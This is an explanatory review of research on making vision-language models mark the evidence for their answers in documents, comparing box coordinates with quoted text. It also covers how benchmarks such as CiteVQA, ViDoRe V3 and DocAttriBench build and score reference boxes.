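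When none of the three Wikipedia documents was the source, the 7B model correctly declined to answer 82.2% of the time. It gave the right answer in 8.8% of cases and a wrong one in 9%. The right answers perhaps came from memory or from one of the three documents that also contained the answer. When the model did answer, a reader would often have seen a box that didn't support the answer, including in some cases where the answer was correct.

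An appendix to the paper describes a model trained on answers alone. It got 67.6% of Wiki-VISA answers right, compared with 65.2% for the model trained on answers and boxes. On Paper-VISA, which neither model had trained on, the answer-only model got 35.2% right and the model with boxes got 36.2%. The model with boxes wrote its answer before the box, so any difference must have come from the training, the instruction to add a box, or chance.

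Training improved the 7B model's answers, which had averaged 49.8% on Wiki-VISA, but the version that never learned to draw boxes improved by 2.4 points more. The paper gives no margins of error, so this gap may mean little, but there is no sign here that learning to locate evidence made the answers more accurate.

Writing the box before the answer didn't help either. On Wiki-VISA, average answer accuracy fell from 65.2% to 62.7%, and box accuracy fell from 54.2% to 50.5%. The model didn't have to base its answer on the box, so this result doesn't rule out gains from a system that shows the model only the marked region.

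### Chain of Evidence: a box for each step

VISA marks one region in one document, but some questions need evidence from several pages. To answer whether the directors of two films had the same nationality, a model may need two pages to identify the directors and two more for their biographies. *Chain of Evidence* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to mark a region at each step.

Their main dataset, Wiki-CoE, has 70,418 questions from an existing collection that identified the sentences supporting each answer. Software matched each sentence to the text on a Wikipedia screenshot and recorded the rectangle around it. The average question has 2.49 boxes. The team also used SlideVQA, a set of questions about presentation slides.

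The model receives five page images and writes its evidence as JSON, a text format that software can read. For each step, it gives an image number, one or more boxes and a short question describing what it was looking for. The steps follow the logic of the question, regardless of the order of the images. The formula in the paper has a factor for each step but none for the answer, so it doesn't show whether the model writes the answer before or after the evidence.

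The researchers first trained Qwen3-VL-8B to find evidence on single pages, then to build chains from sets of five. They compared it with much larger models that had no training on the task:

| Model | Wiki-CoE answers | Wiki-CoE boxes | SlideVQA answers | SlideVQA boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3-VL-8B | 82.3% | 80.4% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5 | 81.2% | 31.7% | 58.5% | 34.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 78.6% | 7.4% | 58.3% | 6.8% |

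The trained model also picked the right documents in the right order for 94.4% of Wiki-CoE questions. Its box score is far higher than VISA's 54.2%, but the test is more lenient. A box passes with an IoU of only 0.3, or if its centre falls inside the correct region, so a box around a whole page would pass if the evidence lay in the middle. The wrong pages in Wiki-CoE are random Wikipedia screenshots, which should be easier to reject than VISA's search results. The sources are always among the five images, so the model never has to decline.

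The three models answer about equally well even though their boxes differ hugely in quality, so a model can evidently answer well without being able to mark its source. The comparison doesn't show whether box training improved the 8B model's answers, because the team didn't train a copy of it on answers alone. Leaving out the single-page stage lowered answer accuracy by 1.2 points on Wiki-CoE and 3.6 on SlideVQA, but it also removed a round of training, so the boxes may not be the reason.

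*Chain of Evidence* also shows that reducing image resolution hurts accuracy more when the text is small. Shrinking the images to 512 by 512 pixels lowered box accuracy on Wiki-CoE from 80.4% to 64.4% and answer accuracy from 82.3% to 72.2%. On slides, which often have larger text, each fell by only about three points.

The model was weakest on questions whose answer had to be inferred from several facts, such as identifying someone's grandfather from two statements about fathers. It chose the right documents for 99.5% of these questions, but got only 38.4% of the boxes and 30.5% of the answers right. These questions make up about 2% of the dataset, so they barely affect the overall scores.

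### Whole elements or single words

In *An LMM for Precisely Grounding Elements in Documents*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to draw boxes around either whole elements or single words and phrases, depending on the instructions. For Norvane, an element-level box would enclose the 2024 table, while a word-level box might enclose only "£41.2 million".

The researchers generated much of the training data because they considered the coordinates from layout parsers too inaccurate. For one set, a vision-language model added new content to CV templates written in LaTeX, a typesetting language. A special command recorded the exact position of chosen phrases as the software laid out the page. For another set, software filled in forms with samples of real handwriting and added the kinds of image defects a camera causes. The model trained on this data learned to find every occurrence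 of a phrase, or every entry under a heading such as work experience.

The resulting model, PreciseDoc, locates text. To train a version that answers questions, PreciseDoc-Reasoner, the team used examples from two existing datasets, one with element boxes and one with word boxes. They gave the correct boxes to a stronger model, which wrote reasoning that referred to them, and kept the examples that the stronger model answered correctly. From these, PreciseDoc-Reasoner learned to write boxes in its reasoning, before the answer, as in *Look as You Think*.

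Reinforcement learning followed, with this reward:

*R* = 0.8 × *R*(answer) + 0.2 × *R*(boxes)

To score the boxes on a page, software pairs each predicted box with at most one correct box. It calculates the share of pairs with an IoU above 0.5, then subtracts the difference between the numbers of predicted and correct boxes, divided by the number of predicted boxes. If the model drew five nearly identical boxes around the 2024 table, one would match and four would be surplus, for a score of 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. The same boxes would score 1 under a rule that only checked whether at least one box fitted the table.

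Without the penalty, the model learned to write long lists of similar boxes and sometimes never reached an answer. On BBox-DocVQA, a test with element-level boxes, answer accuracy was 34.6% without the penalty and 76.0% with it. Average IoU was higher without the penalty (0.72 versus 0.51) because the test doesn't count surplus boxes as errors.

When given a piece of text to find, PreciseDoc put an adequate box around it 81.8% of the time. Its success rate was 97.1% for paragraphs but only 67.7% for single words, possibly because small errors matter more for small boxes. The best general-purpose model reached 54.5% overall. DocOwl-1.5, an older model also trained to locate text, reached 80.4%, so the new data brought only a small gain over DocOwl-1.5.

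On questions that require word-level evidence, PreciseDoc-Reasoner had an average IoU of 0.46, compared with 0.34 for the best competitor. On BBox-DocVQA, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.60 and PreciseDoc-Reasoner scored 0.51, although PreciseDoc-Reasoner had trained on examples from that dataset, which probably raised its score.

Comparisons with untrained models need care. On BBox-DocVQA, a version of Qwen3-VL-235B had an average IoU of 0.48 and GPT-5 had 0.01, but in *Chain of Evidence*, GPT-5 was far ahead of Qwen3-VL-235B. The documents and scoring rules differed, but a reversal this large suggests that in at least one of the tests, some models' coordinates were requested or read in the wrong format.

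Reinforcement learning raised PreciseDoc-Reasoner's answer accuracy on BBox-DocVQA from 69.0% to 76.0%. But most of the reward was for correct answers, and Lu and colleagues don't report a version trained on the answer reward alone, so the boxes may have contributed nothing to this gain. GPT-5.2 answered 91.9% of questions correctly even though its boxes barely overlapped the correct ones (average IoU 0.02). PreciseDoc-Reasoner sometimes marked the right evidence but misread it, mostly in tables and images.

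## Can the model quote its evidence and leave the locating to software?

Models write coordinates badly unless they have been trained to do it. Instead, the model can quote its evidence, and other software can find the quote on the page. For the analyst's question, the model would copy the row "Ferries 41.2", and the software would trace it to the table on page 112 and draw the box.

### Matching the answer to the page

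Early systems of this kind searched the page for the answer itself. Many older tests use forms and receipts, where the answer is a short string printed on the page, such as a date or a total. Text recognition software (OCR) records each piece of text with its position, so finding the string also gives its bounding box.

In *DLaVA* (2024), Mohammadshirazi, Guha Neogi and colleagues used software to detect the text regions on a page and give each an ID. An existing vision-language model could then give the ID of the region that held the answer, without further training. Their evaluation scores the position of an answer as well as its wording, and in the abstract they credit it with "ultimately reducing the risks of AI hallucinations". Scoring positions can reveal a wrong box, but it doesn't change the model's answers.

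*ARIAL* (Mohammadshirazi et al., 2025) divides the work among several programs. OCR software reads the page, a search picks the three to five pieces of text closest to the question, and a language model answers from those. The system then looks for the answer in the recognised text. It accepts an exact match, a match that differs by up to two characters, or a piece of text close enough in meaning. If the answer spans several pieces, the system draws one box around them all.

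On DocVQA, ARIAL scored 88.7 out of 100 for the wording of its answers and 50.1 for the position of its boxes, compared with 85.9 and 46.2 for DLaVA. But ARIAL's answering model was more than twice as large and had been trained on DocVQA questions. The boxes can't have improved the answers, since the software adds them afterwards. The search may have helped a little, since the score for wording fell to 86.2 when the researchers gave the model all the text on the page.

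Matching an answer to the page works less well on a document like Norvane's annual report. The string "£41.2 million" also appears on page 14, where it refers to new ships, so the software needs more than the string to pick the right occurrence. ARIAL uses words from the question and the surrounding text as clues. Allowing two wrong characters in a match makes sense for misread words, but it would also let 41.2 match 47.2.

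If the analyst asks how much ferry profit grew, the answer of £2.6 million may not appear in the report. ARIAL can still mark the two figures it subtracted, because its calculation step lists them. It has no such list for an answer that draws on two paragraphs and a chart to explain why profits grew. CiteVQA has many questions like this, and its English reference answers have a median length of 264 characters, according to Liu and colleagues. Software would rarely find such an answer by searching the page for it.

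### From a quote to a box

Liu and colleagues, at Aalto University in Finland, had models quote their evidence separately from the answer. Each quote should be an exact copy of a sentence, table row, cell, caption or note. The model can't quote a picture, so it has to cite a figure by quoting its caption or a note.

The layout parser MinerU divides each document into blocks, with a median of 388. Software cuts out an image of each block, and an embedding model turns the images and quotes into lists of numbers for comparison, as in VISA's page search. The researchers compared quotes with images because about 30% of the evidence is in tables and figures, where extracted text often matches poorly. Comparing the same quotes with extracted text found 5 to 14 percentage points less of the evidence.

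The software searches the whole document and ignores any page numbers from the model, which the researchers considered unreliable. It then assigns each quote to a different block, choosing the assignment *π* that maximises the total similarity:

∑ⱼ *S*(*u*ⱼ, *π*(*u*ⱼ))

Here *u*ⱼ is a quote, *π*(*u*ⱼ) is its block and *S* is the similarity between them. Suppose the model answers the question about ferry profit growth with one quote from each year's table, and the similarities are as follows:

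| Quote | 2024 table | 2023 table |
|---|---|---|
| "Ferries 41.2" | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| "Ferries 38.6" | 0.79 | 0.77 |

If the software matched each quote separately, both would go to the 2024 table. Instead, it assigns each quote to a different table and picks the assignment with the highest total score. The correct assignment scores 0.82 + 0.77 = 1.59 and the reverse scores 0.75 + 0.79 = 1.54, so the software marks both tables correctly. But allowing only one quote per table can cause errors. If the model quoted the heading row and the ferry row of the 2024 table, one of those quotes might be matched to the 2023 table.

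Parsing and embedding a document takes a minute or so of computing at most, and the system can reuse the results for later questions.

### The same models with coordinates and with quotes

The researchers started with the 987 CiteVQA questions about a single document. They dropped 268, mostly because the PDF was no longer available or the marked text wasn't at the location given in the reference. The remaining 719 questions cover 440 PDFs in English and Chinese, with a median length of 34 pages.

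Six open models answered every question twice from the same page images, once prompted for coordinates (the original CiteVQA prompt) and once prompted for quotes. In the table, "evidence found" is the share of crucial evidence that the boxes matched. An element counts as crucial if a test model could no longer answer without it. "Attribution hallucination" is the share of correct answers that lacked adequate evidence. Another model scored the answers out of 100.

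| Model | Evidence found: coordinates → quotes | Attribution hallucination: coordinates → quotes | Answer score: coordinates → quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.3% → 39.9% | 97.0% → 41.2% | 59.6 → 53.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 1.3% → 34.9% | 92.1% → 47.0% | 61.9 → 60.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.0% → 25.9% | 87.3% → 65.4% | 89.7 → 89.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8.1% → 46.9% | 82.1% → 40.5% | 91.8 → 90.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.3% → 29.9% | 95.9% → 48.0% | 39.5 → 37.2 |
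| Gemma-4-31B | 7.8% → 44.5% | 87.1% → 38.6% | 78.7 → 77.0 |

With quotes, the systems found far more of the evidence, but all six answer scores fell, five of them by at most 2.3 points. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 6.2 points, mainly on calculations. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the prompts. The coordinate prompt contained a worked calculation, which led the model to write out its arithmetic, while the quote prompt encouraged it to give only the answer. The evidence format was therefore not quite the only difference between the two conditions.

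The comparison changes little if the test is stricter or more lenient about the edges of boxes. When Qwen3-VL-8B gave coordinates, it named the right page for 30.7% of the evidence, but only 5.8% had a box with an IoU of at least 0.1, and the test requires 0.5. When it gave quotes, the figure was 42.3% at an IoU of 0.1 and fell only to 39.2% at 0.7, because the boxes have the parser's edges.

Those edges might give quotes an unfair advantage, since CiteVQA also used MinerU to set the correct regions. To check, the researchers repeated the quote test with Docling, an independent parser. The systems found 3 to 6 points less of the evidence, but still far more than with coordinates. Quotes also worked about as well on scanned documents as on others, although only 82 questions concerned scans.

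Some models often gave no usable citation. Qwen3-VL-30B wrote a readable box in only 33.1% of its responses to the coordinate prompt. In most of the others, it answered the question but located the evidence by page number, section title or table name. Qwen3.5-9B gave usable quotes in only 49.2% of its responses to the quote prompt, which helps explain its low score.

### How much the search contributes

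The quote interface adds a parser and a search engine, either of which might find evidence without much help from the model. Liu and colleagues tested this possibility in three ways.

First, they moved each box the model had drawn to the block it overlapped most on the same page. This corrects a badly drawn box around the right table, but not a box on the wrong page. Next, they searched using only the question and returned as many blocks as the model had cited with quotes. Finally, they added the model's answer to the search. The table gives the percentage of evidence found for all 719 questions, so a few figures differ slightly from those above.

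| Model | Coordinates | Boxes moved to blocks | Question only | Question and answer | Quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.3 | 9.8 | 27.1 | 38.4 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 1.3 | 5.0 | 27.6 | 37.4 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.9 | 14.8 | 22.7 | 32.5 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 7.8 | 22.9 | 25.8 | 40.5 | 44.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.3 | 6.5 | 29.1 | 41.8 | 29.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7.8 | 23.5 | 27.3 | 42.8 | 44.5 |

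Moving the boxes to blocks helped, but every model still scored well below its result with quotes. Searching with the question alone was much more effective, even though the model supplied only the number of blocks to return. On average, this search accounts for about 70% of the gain from coordinates to quotes. With a fixed limit of five blocks per question, it found 39.9% of the evidence, as much as Qwen3-VL-8B did with about two quotes per response.

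How much the quotes help therefore depends on the model. Compared with the question, they added 17 to 19 points for Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B, but less than one point for Gemma-3-12B.

Adding the answer to the search made it perform as well as the quotes on average, and better for three models. Liu and colleagues see this as further evidence that models express location in ordinary language, because the answer also comes from the model. That is reasonable, since an answer that mentions ferries, 2024 and £41.2 million contains good search terms. But the result also means software can often find the right region after the model has finished, without the model citing anything. This is post-rationalisation by software, so the box doesn't show which part of the page the model used.

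The quotes still helped when the model's answer was correct, leading to 4.5 to 7.1 points more of the evidence than searching with the question and answer. This advantage disappeared when the answer was wrong, and both methods then did little better than searching with the question alone. The two methods also tended to succeed on different questions. Choosing the better result for each question would have found 51.9% of the evidence, averaged over the six models and a version trained to quote, compared with 40.8% for the question and answer alone. A real system wouldn't know which result to choose, but it could show both, though that would mean more boxes.

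Even the best models missed more than half of the evidence when using quotes to locate it. The parser was only a small part of the problem, since a perfect search of its blocks would have found 88.2% of the evidence. Qwen3-VL-8B, at least, usually missed evidence because it never quoted the relevant passage. For example, for a question about emission thresholds, it quoted three related passages from pages 6 to 8, but the marked paragraph was on page 17.

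Figures were the hardest evidence to locate. Qwen3-VL-8B found 38.1% of the text evidence and 35.4% of the tables, but only 9.9% of the figures. When asked about the colours and shapes in a chart, it wrote a description instead of a quote, and the software matched the description to a heading on the previous page. Searching with the question and answer instead of the description found the chart.

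### Training a model to quote better

Marking the correct regions in long documents is expensive, so Liu and colleagues looked for a way to train a model without them. They used GRPO on Qwen3-VL-8B, with 1,584 questions that had reference answers. For each question, the model wrote eight responses, and the software found the regions that matched the quotes. A second model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared each answer with the reference and looked at images of the regions. It gave scores from 0 to 5 for the correctness of the answer (*a*), the relevance of the evidence (*e*₁) and how fully the evidence covered what the answer needed (*e*₂). The reward was:

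*r* = (*a* / 5) × (*e*₁ + *e*₂) / 10

Suppose the model correctly answers that ferry profit grew by £2.6 million but quotes only the 2024 table. With scores of 5 for the answer, 5 for relevance and 3 for coverage, the reward is 1 × 8/10 = 0.8. If the model also quotes the 2023 table, the reward can rise to 1.0. If the answer scores 0, the reward is 0 even with perfect evidence.

Training had these effects:

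| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence found | 39.9% | 51.3% |
| Citation precision | 37.6% | 26.5% |
| Regions cited per response | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Attribution hallucination | 41.2% | 28.4% |
| Strict Attributed Accuracy (answer and evidence both adequate) | 22.4% | 33.8% |
| Answer score | 53.4 | 60.4 |

The model found more evidence largely by citing more regions. When the researchers kept only as many citations as the untrained model had given, the trained model found about 31% of the evidence, nine percentage points less than before training. The reward does little to discourage extra citations. Under the scoring model's instructions, relevance earns full marks if one region clearly contains the needed fact, so citing three irrelevant paragraphs along with the right table might not lower the score. PreciseDoc-Reasoner's reward, by contrast, penalized surplus boxes.

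Some of the extra citations were probably useful. Any region outside the marked evidence counts as wrong in the precision figure, even if it supports the answer. On the 597 questions where the trained model cited more regions than before, the average relevance score from a separate judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, rose from 52.3 to 60.1. But almost five boxes per answer give the analyst more to read, and the one with the error may be easier to overlook.

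The rise in the answer score doesn't prove that training on evidence makes answers more accurate, because the reward also depended on the answer being correct, and the researchers didn't train a version on answers alone. The final score of 60.4 is also barely above the 59.6 that the untrained model achieved with the coordinate prompt, so training may only have recovered the points lost by changing the prompt. The researchers trained only one model, once.

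### Weak grounding or an awkward format?

In *CiteVQA*, Ma and colleagues conclude that small open models lack the basic grounding reliability that professional auditing requires. Liu and colleagues think the failure comes largely from the coordinate format, and that the models encode more about where the evidence is than their boxes show.

Ma and colleagues addressed the objection that their test might only measure how precisely a model draws boxes. They sorted the failed responses and found that imprecise edges explained 1–5% of failures, boxes on the wrong page or the wrong element explained 35–52%, and the rest were wrong answers. They also point out that many models often fail to name even the right page, which would be hard to explain by imprecise drawing.

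However, these categories can't distinguish a model that selected the wrong evidence from one that selected the right evidence but gave the wrong coordinates. If a model selects the 2024 table but its coordinates fall on a paragraph further down, the response counts as a wrong element. A response with no box counts as a wrong page, although Qwen3-VL-30B often described the location in words in such responses.

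The CiteVQA prompt may have caused some errors. It asks for the left, top, right and bottom edges in that order, but one of its examples puts a line that looks like a table's title in a box 14 units wide and 306 tall. With the axes swapped, the box would be shaped like a line of text. A model that followed this example could therefore find the right place but write the numbers in the wrong order. Neither team discusses this. Rescoring the existing responses with the axes swapped would show whether it affected the results.

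The results with quotes partly support Liu and colleagues. Searching with Qwen3.5-27B's quotes found 19 points more than searching with the question, which would be unlikely if the model had no ability to locate the evidence. Gemma-3-12B's quotes barely improved on the question, so they show little sign of a hidden ability, although its answers did improve the search. The comparison with coordinates also overstates the models' ability to locate evidence, because most of the average gain came from the search engine.

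VISA gives more direct evidence that the format matters, at least on single pages. Without a search engine, an untrained model picked the right element from a list far more often than it drew the right box. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model could name one of the parser's blocks, much as in DLaVA, but they did not test this on CiteVQA's long documents.

Some closed models do well with coordinates, so the format can't be the whole explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, found 68.9% of the evidence on CiteVQA's single-document questions. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that open models haven't yet learned to write coordinates for documents. But the closed models also had better inputs. Gemini received the original PDFs and GPT-5.4 received full-size page images, while most open models received smaller images. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the gap. When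 they halved the number of pixels for Qwen3-VL-235B, the share of evidence it found fell from 11.3% to 4.2%.

Small models can also learn to locate evidence. To check the quality of their data, Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B with the method from *AgenticOCR* (2026), in which the model can use a tool to zoom in on part of a page and receive the recognised text with its position on the full page. After training on 3,000 examples, the model was tested on about 200 questions on financial documents, and scored 82.8% on a lenient measure of evidence found and 40.6% on an exact one. The tool supplied positions that the model would otherwise have had to estimate, so this result doesn't show that the model can write coordinates unaided.

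Both sides seem partly right. Open models can identify more of their evidence than their coordinates show, and much of their apparent inability to find it comes from a lack of training in giving coordinates. But they also fail to quote a large share of the evidence, and changing the format won't fix that.

### When the quote is invented

The quote interface can make a hallucinated answer look grounded, because the software assigns every quote to a block, even if the quote appears nowhere in the document. Suppose the model gives the wrong figure of £47.2 million and invents the quote "Ferries 47.2". The closest block may well be the 2024 table, so the analyst sees a box around the right table beside a wrong answer. The analyst would catch the error by reading the table, but might miss it after only a glance at the box. Software that looked for an exact text match, as ARIAL tries to do with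 answers, could at least warn the analyst that the quote doesn't exist.

However, requiring an exact match would raise many false alarms. Although the prompt asked for exact copies, only 15–40% of the six models' quotes appeared word for word in a single block. Some of the others spanned multiple blocks, and some were paraphrases. The parser also ran with table recognition switched off, so quotes from tables may have had no text to match.

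Liu and colleagues suggest withholding citations that have low similarity to their assigned block, since these are wrong more often. But "Ferries 47.2" differs from the real row by only one digit, and an embedding model may give the two a high similarity score. The software would have to compare the figures to catch that error.

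## How is an evidence box judged right or wrong?

Researchers score an evidence box by comparing it with a reference box that they treat as correct. When Liu and colleagues compared coordinates with quotes, they used CiteVQA's reference boxes and required an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5. Other tests use different reference boxes and scoring rules, so a box that passes one test may fail another.

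### Reference boxes from human annotators

For ViDoRe V3, Loison and colleagues had 76 people with qualifications and work experience in the relevant fields mark the evidence. For each question, one to three annotators rated candidate pages for relevance and drew boxes around the relevant text, tables or images. The instructions set no rule for how much a box should enclose.

To measure agreement, the researchers merged each annotator's boxes on a page into one zone and compared the zones pixel by pixel. The average IoU was 0.50, and the average pixel F1, a more lenient measure of overlap, was 0.60. IoU ranged from 0.44 for French physics lectures to 0.62 for pharmaceutical documents. Annotators usually agreed on which content was relevant, but some drew tight boxes while others included surrounding content. For the question about ferry profits, one annotator might mark the ferry row and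 another the whole table.

Agreement also varied a lot from pair to pair. If every pair had an IoU of 0.50, the average F1 would be about 0.67, but it was 0.60.

Because several boxes can be valid, Loison and colleagues compare a model with each annotator separately and keep the highest F1. They averaged over all pairs of annotators to get the human score, so keeping the highest F1 for models favours them slightly. But the models had to follow rules the annotators did not, such as drawing at most five boxes per page and enclosing adjacent units in one box.

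On pages where the annotators' average IoU was at least 0.7, both tested models scored more than three times as high as on the full set, but still well below the annotators. Disagreement among annotators about the right box may explain part of the models' low scores, but pages on which people agree may also be easier.

### Covering one element at a time

In *CiteVQA*, Ma and colleagues avoid disagreement about box edges by taking every reference box from a layout parser. One model collects elements that belong together, and a model then writes a question and answer from them, using templates based on real questions. The team discards any question that a model gets wrong when given only the collected evidence, and any that Qwen3-VL-235B can answer without documents.

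Software then covers one element at a time, and a strong model tries to answer from the rest. If it fails, the covered element counts as crucial evidence. Suppose the question is how much Norvane's ferry profit grew from 2023 to 2024. Covering either year's table should make the model fail, so both tables are crucial. A paragraph that only mentions the ferry business's growth would count as supplementary evidence. The team discards any question that has no crucial element.

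Experts with doctoral-level training rated 200 of the resulting examples and gave the evidence an average of 4.91 out of 5. They were instructed to judge whether the marked evidence supported the answer, but not whether another part of the document supported it equally well.

Training Qwen3-VL-8B to locate evidence, using 3,000 of these automatic examples, provided another, indirect test. Ma and colleagues trained a second copy on 5,000 human-annotated examples from ViDoRe V3. On the lenient measure, the two copies found almost the same share of the evidence in financial documents (82.8% with automatic examples and 83.0% with human-annotated ones). On held-out ViDoRe V3 pages, the copy trained on automatic examples did slightly worse (79.5% against 83.4%).

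### Measuring the loss of confidence

CiteVQA's masking test records only whether the answer fails. De Grandis and colleagues developed a finer version, MAPPET, which measures how much masking an element lowers the probability of the correct answer. They used it to build DocAttriBench, a set of about 296,000 single-page questions drawn from existing datasets.

MAPPET uses perplexity, which is low when a model considers a text probable. For a page image *I* and an answer with the tokens *t*₁, …, *t*_N, the perplexity is:

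ρ(*I*) = exp(−(1/*N*) ∑ᵢ log *P*(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁, *I*))

The score of a region *Q* compares the page with *Q* covered, written *I* \ *Q*, with the full page:

Δ(*Q*) = log ρ(*I* \ *Q*) − log ρ(*I*)

MAPPET scores a region by how much the log of the answer's perplexity rises when the region is covered, which equals the drop in the answer's average log-probability per token. Suppose a model sees all of page 112 and gives each token of the sentence "The ferry division made £41.2 million" a probability of 0.8. The perplexity is 1/0.8 = 1.25. If covering the table lowers the probability to 0.2, the perplexity rises to 5 and the table's score is log 5 − log 1.25 = 1.39. Covering a paragraph above the table might lower the probability only to 0.78, for a score of 0.03, so MAPPET would choose the table.

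To build the dataset, De Grandis and colleagues first had Qwen2.5-VL-7B rewrite short answers as full sentences. In a sample of 200 rewritten answers, 4.5% contained an invented detail, mostly a slightly altered name or title. The same model then scored every element that the parser Docling found on the page.

The team then discarded an example if its best element scored below 0.1 (a fall of about 10% in the probability per token) or led the second-best by less than 0.1. These filters are meant to remove answers that appear in several places on the page, depend on scattered evidence, or have no support there. Where a source dataset already had boxes, the team kept an example if its existing box scored above 0.1.

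Existing boxes need checking. De Grandis and colleagues inspected 100 examples from Paper-VISA, a dataset in which a model wrote each question to fit a red box on the page. In 23 examples, the question and answer did not match the box. Some had hallucinated answers or asked about the red box itself, and 33 had at least one of these errors. VISA's scores on this dataset may therefore understate how often its models found the right evidence.

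To check MAPPET's choices, three annotators marked every valid evidence box in 100 examples from each source. After filtering, the element chosen with Qwen2.5-VL-7B matched one of their boxes in 98.9% of the DocVQA examples. This fell to 88.0% when the team also counted an example as wrong if the source dataset's own answer contained a hallucination. By this stricter count, the match rate was 74.6% on LongDocURL, a set of questions on long documents. With a larger Qwen model, which the team tested for comparison, filtering raised the match rate on VISA's pages from 57.8% to 88.1%.

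A second check measured how much covering the chosen element lowered the answer's probability on 1,600 test examples. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average log-probability per token fell by 0.914, to about 40% of the original per-token probability. Covering a random region of the same size lowered it by 0.232, to about 79%. The results from InternVL2.5-8B are better evidence because that model had no part in selecting the elements. Its log-probability fell by 0.714 when the chosen element was covered and by 0.178 when a random region was.

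The random region is also a weak control, since it can fall on a blank part of the page. Covering another table or paragraph of similar size would be a harder test.

### When the same fact appears twice

Repeated facts, which Yuan and colleagues found to be fairly common in long PDFs, can also distort reference boxes made by masking. If a note under the 2024 table also gives the ferry profit, the table and the note both get a MAPPET score near zero, so the filter drops the question. This keeps many ambiguous reference boxes out of DocAttriBench, but it also underrepresents pages that state the same fact more than once, as annual reports often do. The benchmark also has no questions that need two regions, because the team discarded examples with several evidence boxes.

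When a document states the same fact more than once, the masking test in *CiteVQA* can be too strict or too lenient. For example, the chief executive's letter on page 3 might also say that the ferry division made £41.2 million, while the collected evidence includes only the table. The model in the masking test is never given the letter, so it fails without the table, and the table is counted as crucial. A system that cites the letter then gets no credit for finding crucial evidence, even though the letter supports its answer.

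Now suppose the question is about profit growth, and the collected evidence includes the letter and both tables. Covering the 2024 table doesn't make the model fail, because the letter also has the 2024 figure, so only the 2023 table is crucial. A system that cites only that table has found all the crucial evidence, although its box supports just one of the two figures in the subtraction.

### How much overlap is enough?

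The usual way to score a model's box *b* against a reference box *b** is by IoU, their shared area divided by the total area they cover. VISA, CiteVQA and DocAttriBench all put the pass mark at 0.5. Loison and colleagues instead report pixel F1, also known as the Dice coefficient, which has no pass mark:

Pixel F1 = 2 × area of *b* ∩ *b** / (area of *b* + area of *b**)

Suppose a page is 1,000 by 1,400 pixels, and the reference box covers a paragraph 400 pixels wide and 100 tall, an area of 40,000 pixels.

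| Model's box | Shared area | IoU | Pixel F1 | Passes at 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the paragraph (400 × 60) | 24,000 | 0.60 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Right size, but 40 pixels too low (400 × 100) | 24,000 | 0.43 | 0.60 | No |
| The line with the answer (400 × 20) | 8,000 | 0.20 | 0.33 | No |
| The whole page (1,000 × 1,400) | 40,000 | 0.03 | 0.06 | No |

The first two boxes cover the same amount of the paragraph, but the second fails because it also covers 16,000 pixels outside it. The first passes even if the answer is in the 40% it leaves out, because IoU depends only on areas. The third box fails even though it contains the answer. That is fair in *CiteVQA*, which prompts models to mark complete elements, but a reader might well prefer the single line.

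Ma and colleagues also classify failures using a more forgiving measure, which divides the shared area by the area of the smaller box. The single line and the whole page both score 1 on it. When the answer and page are correct, a failed box counts as imprecise if its IoU is between 0.3 and 0.5 or it scores at least 0.5 on the forgiving measure. Otherwise it counts as the wrong element. Because even a box around a single line or a whole page would count as imprecise, this classification supports their claim that most badly placed boxes miss the evidence altogether.

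The 0.5 threshold can still reject good evidence. In Liu and colleagues' study, some crucial elements could not have been matched even with a perfect search. For most of these, a parser block contained the evidence but was larger or smaller than the reference box.

### Scoring several boxes at once

Many answers need more than one box, so researchers also count how many of the right elements a model found and how many of its boxes were right. In *CiteVQA*, Ma and colleagues define these as:

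- Recall = crucial elements matched by at least one of the model's boxes / all crucial elements
- Precision = the model's boxes that match any marked evidence / all the model's boxes
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A predicted box matches an evidence box if both are on the same page and their intersection over union (IoU) is at least 0.5. Matches to supplementary evidence also count as correct when calculating precision, so a model isn't penalized for citing it. Page recall is the share of pages with crucial evidence on which the model drew at least one box.

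Suppose the model marks the 2024 table and two irrelevant paragraphs for the growth question. It has found one of the two crucial elements, so recall is 0.5. One of its three boxes is right, so precision is 0.33 and F1 is 0.4.

According to Liu and colleagues, the scoring software that Ma and colleagues released differs slightly from the published formula. It calculates precision by dividing the number of marked elements found by the number of boxes drawn. If a model draws two almost identical boxes around the 2024 table, precision is 1 by the published formula and 0.5 by the software.

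Box F1 in DocAttriBench pairs each reference box with at most one of the model's boxes, starting with the highest IoU. Any box left over counts as an error. Each question normally has one reference box, so a model that finds it scores 0.67 with one surplus box and 0.33 with four. De Grandis and colleagues count a response as correct overall only if box F1 and answer accuracy both exceed 0.5, so a response with two surplus boxes fails because its box F1 is exactly 0.5.

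ViDoRe V3 merges a model's boxes on a page into one zone before scoring, so duplicate boxes don't lower the score. All three tests report a score called F1, but the numbers are not comparable.

### Strict Attributed Accuracy

The main score in *CiteVQA* combines the answer with the evidence. A language model acts as judge and gives two marks from 0 to 5. The first, Ans, is for how well the answer matches the reference answer. For the second, Rel, the judge looks at images of the cited regions and rates how well they support the answer. Ma and colleagues then define Strict Attributed Accuracy (SAA) for each question, with Rec for recall:

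SAA = 1 if Ans ≥ 4 and (Rel ≥ 4 or Rec ≥ 0.6); otherwise SAA = 0

A model's overall SAA is the share of questions on which it scores 1. The evidence passes if it matches enough of the crucial elements or if the judge accepts it. The judge's review allows for valid evidence outside the crucial elements, such as the chief executive's letter.

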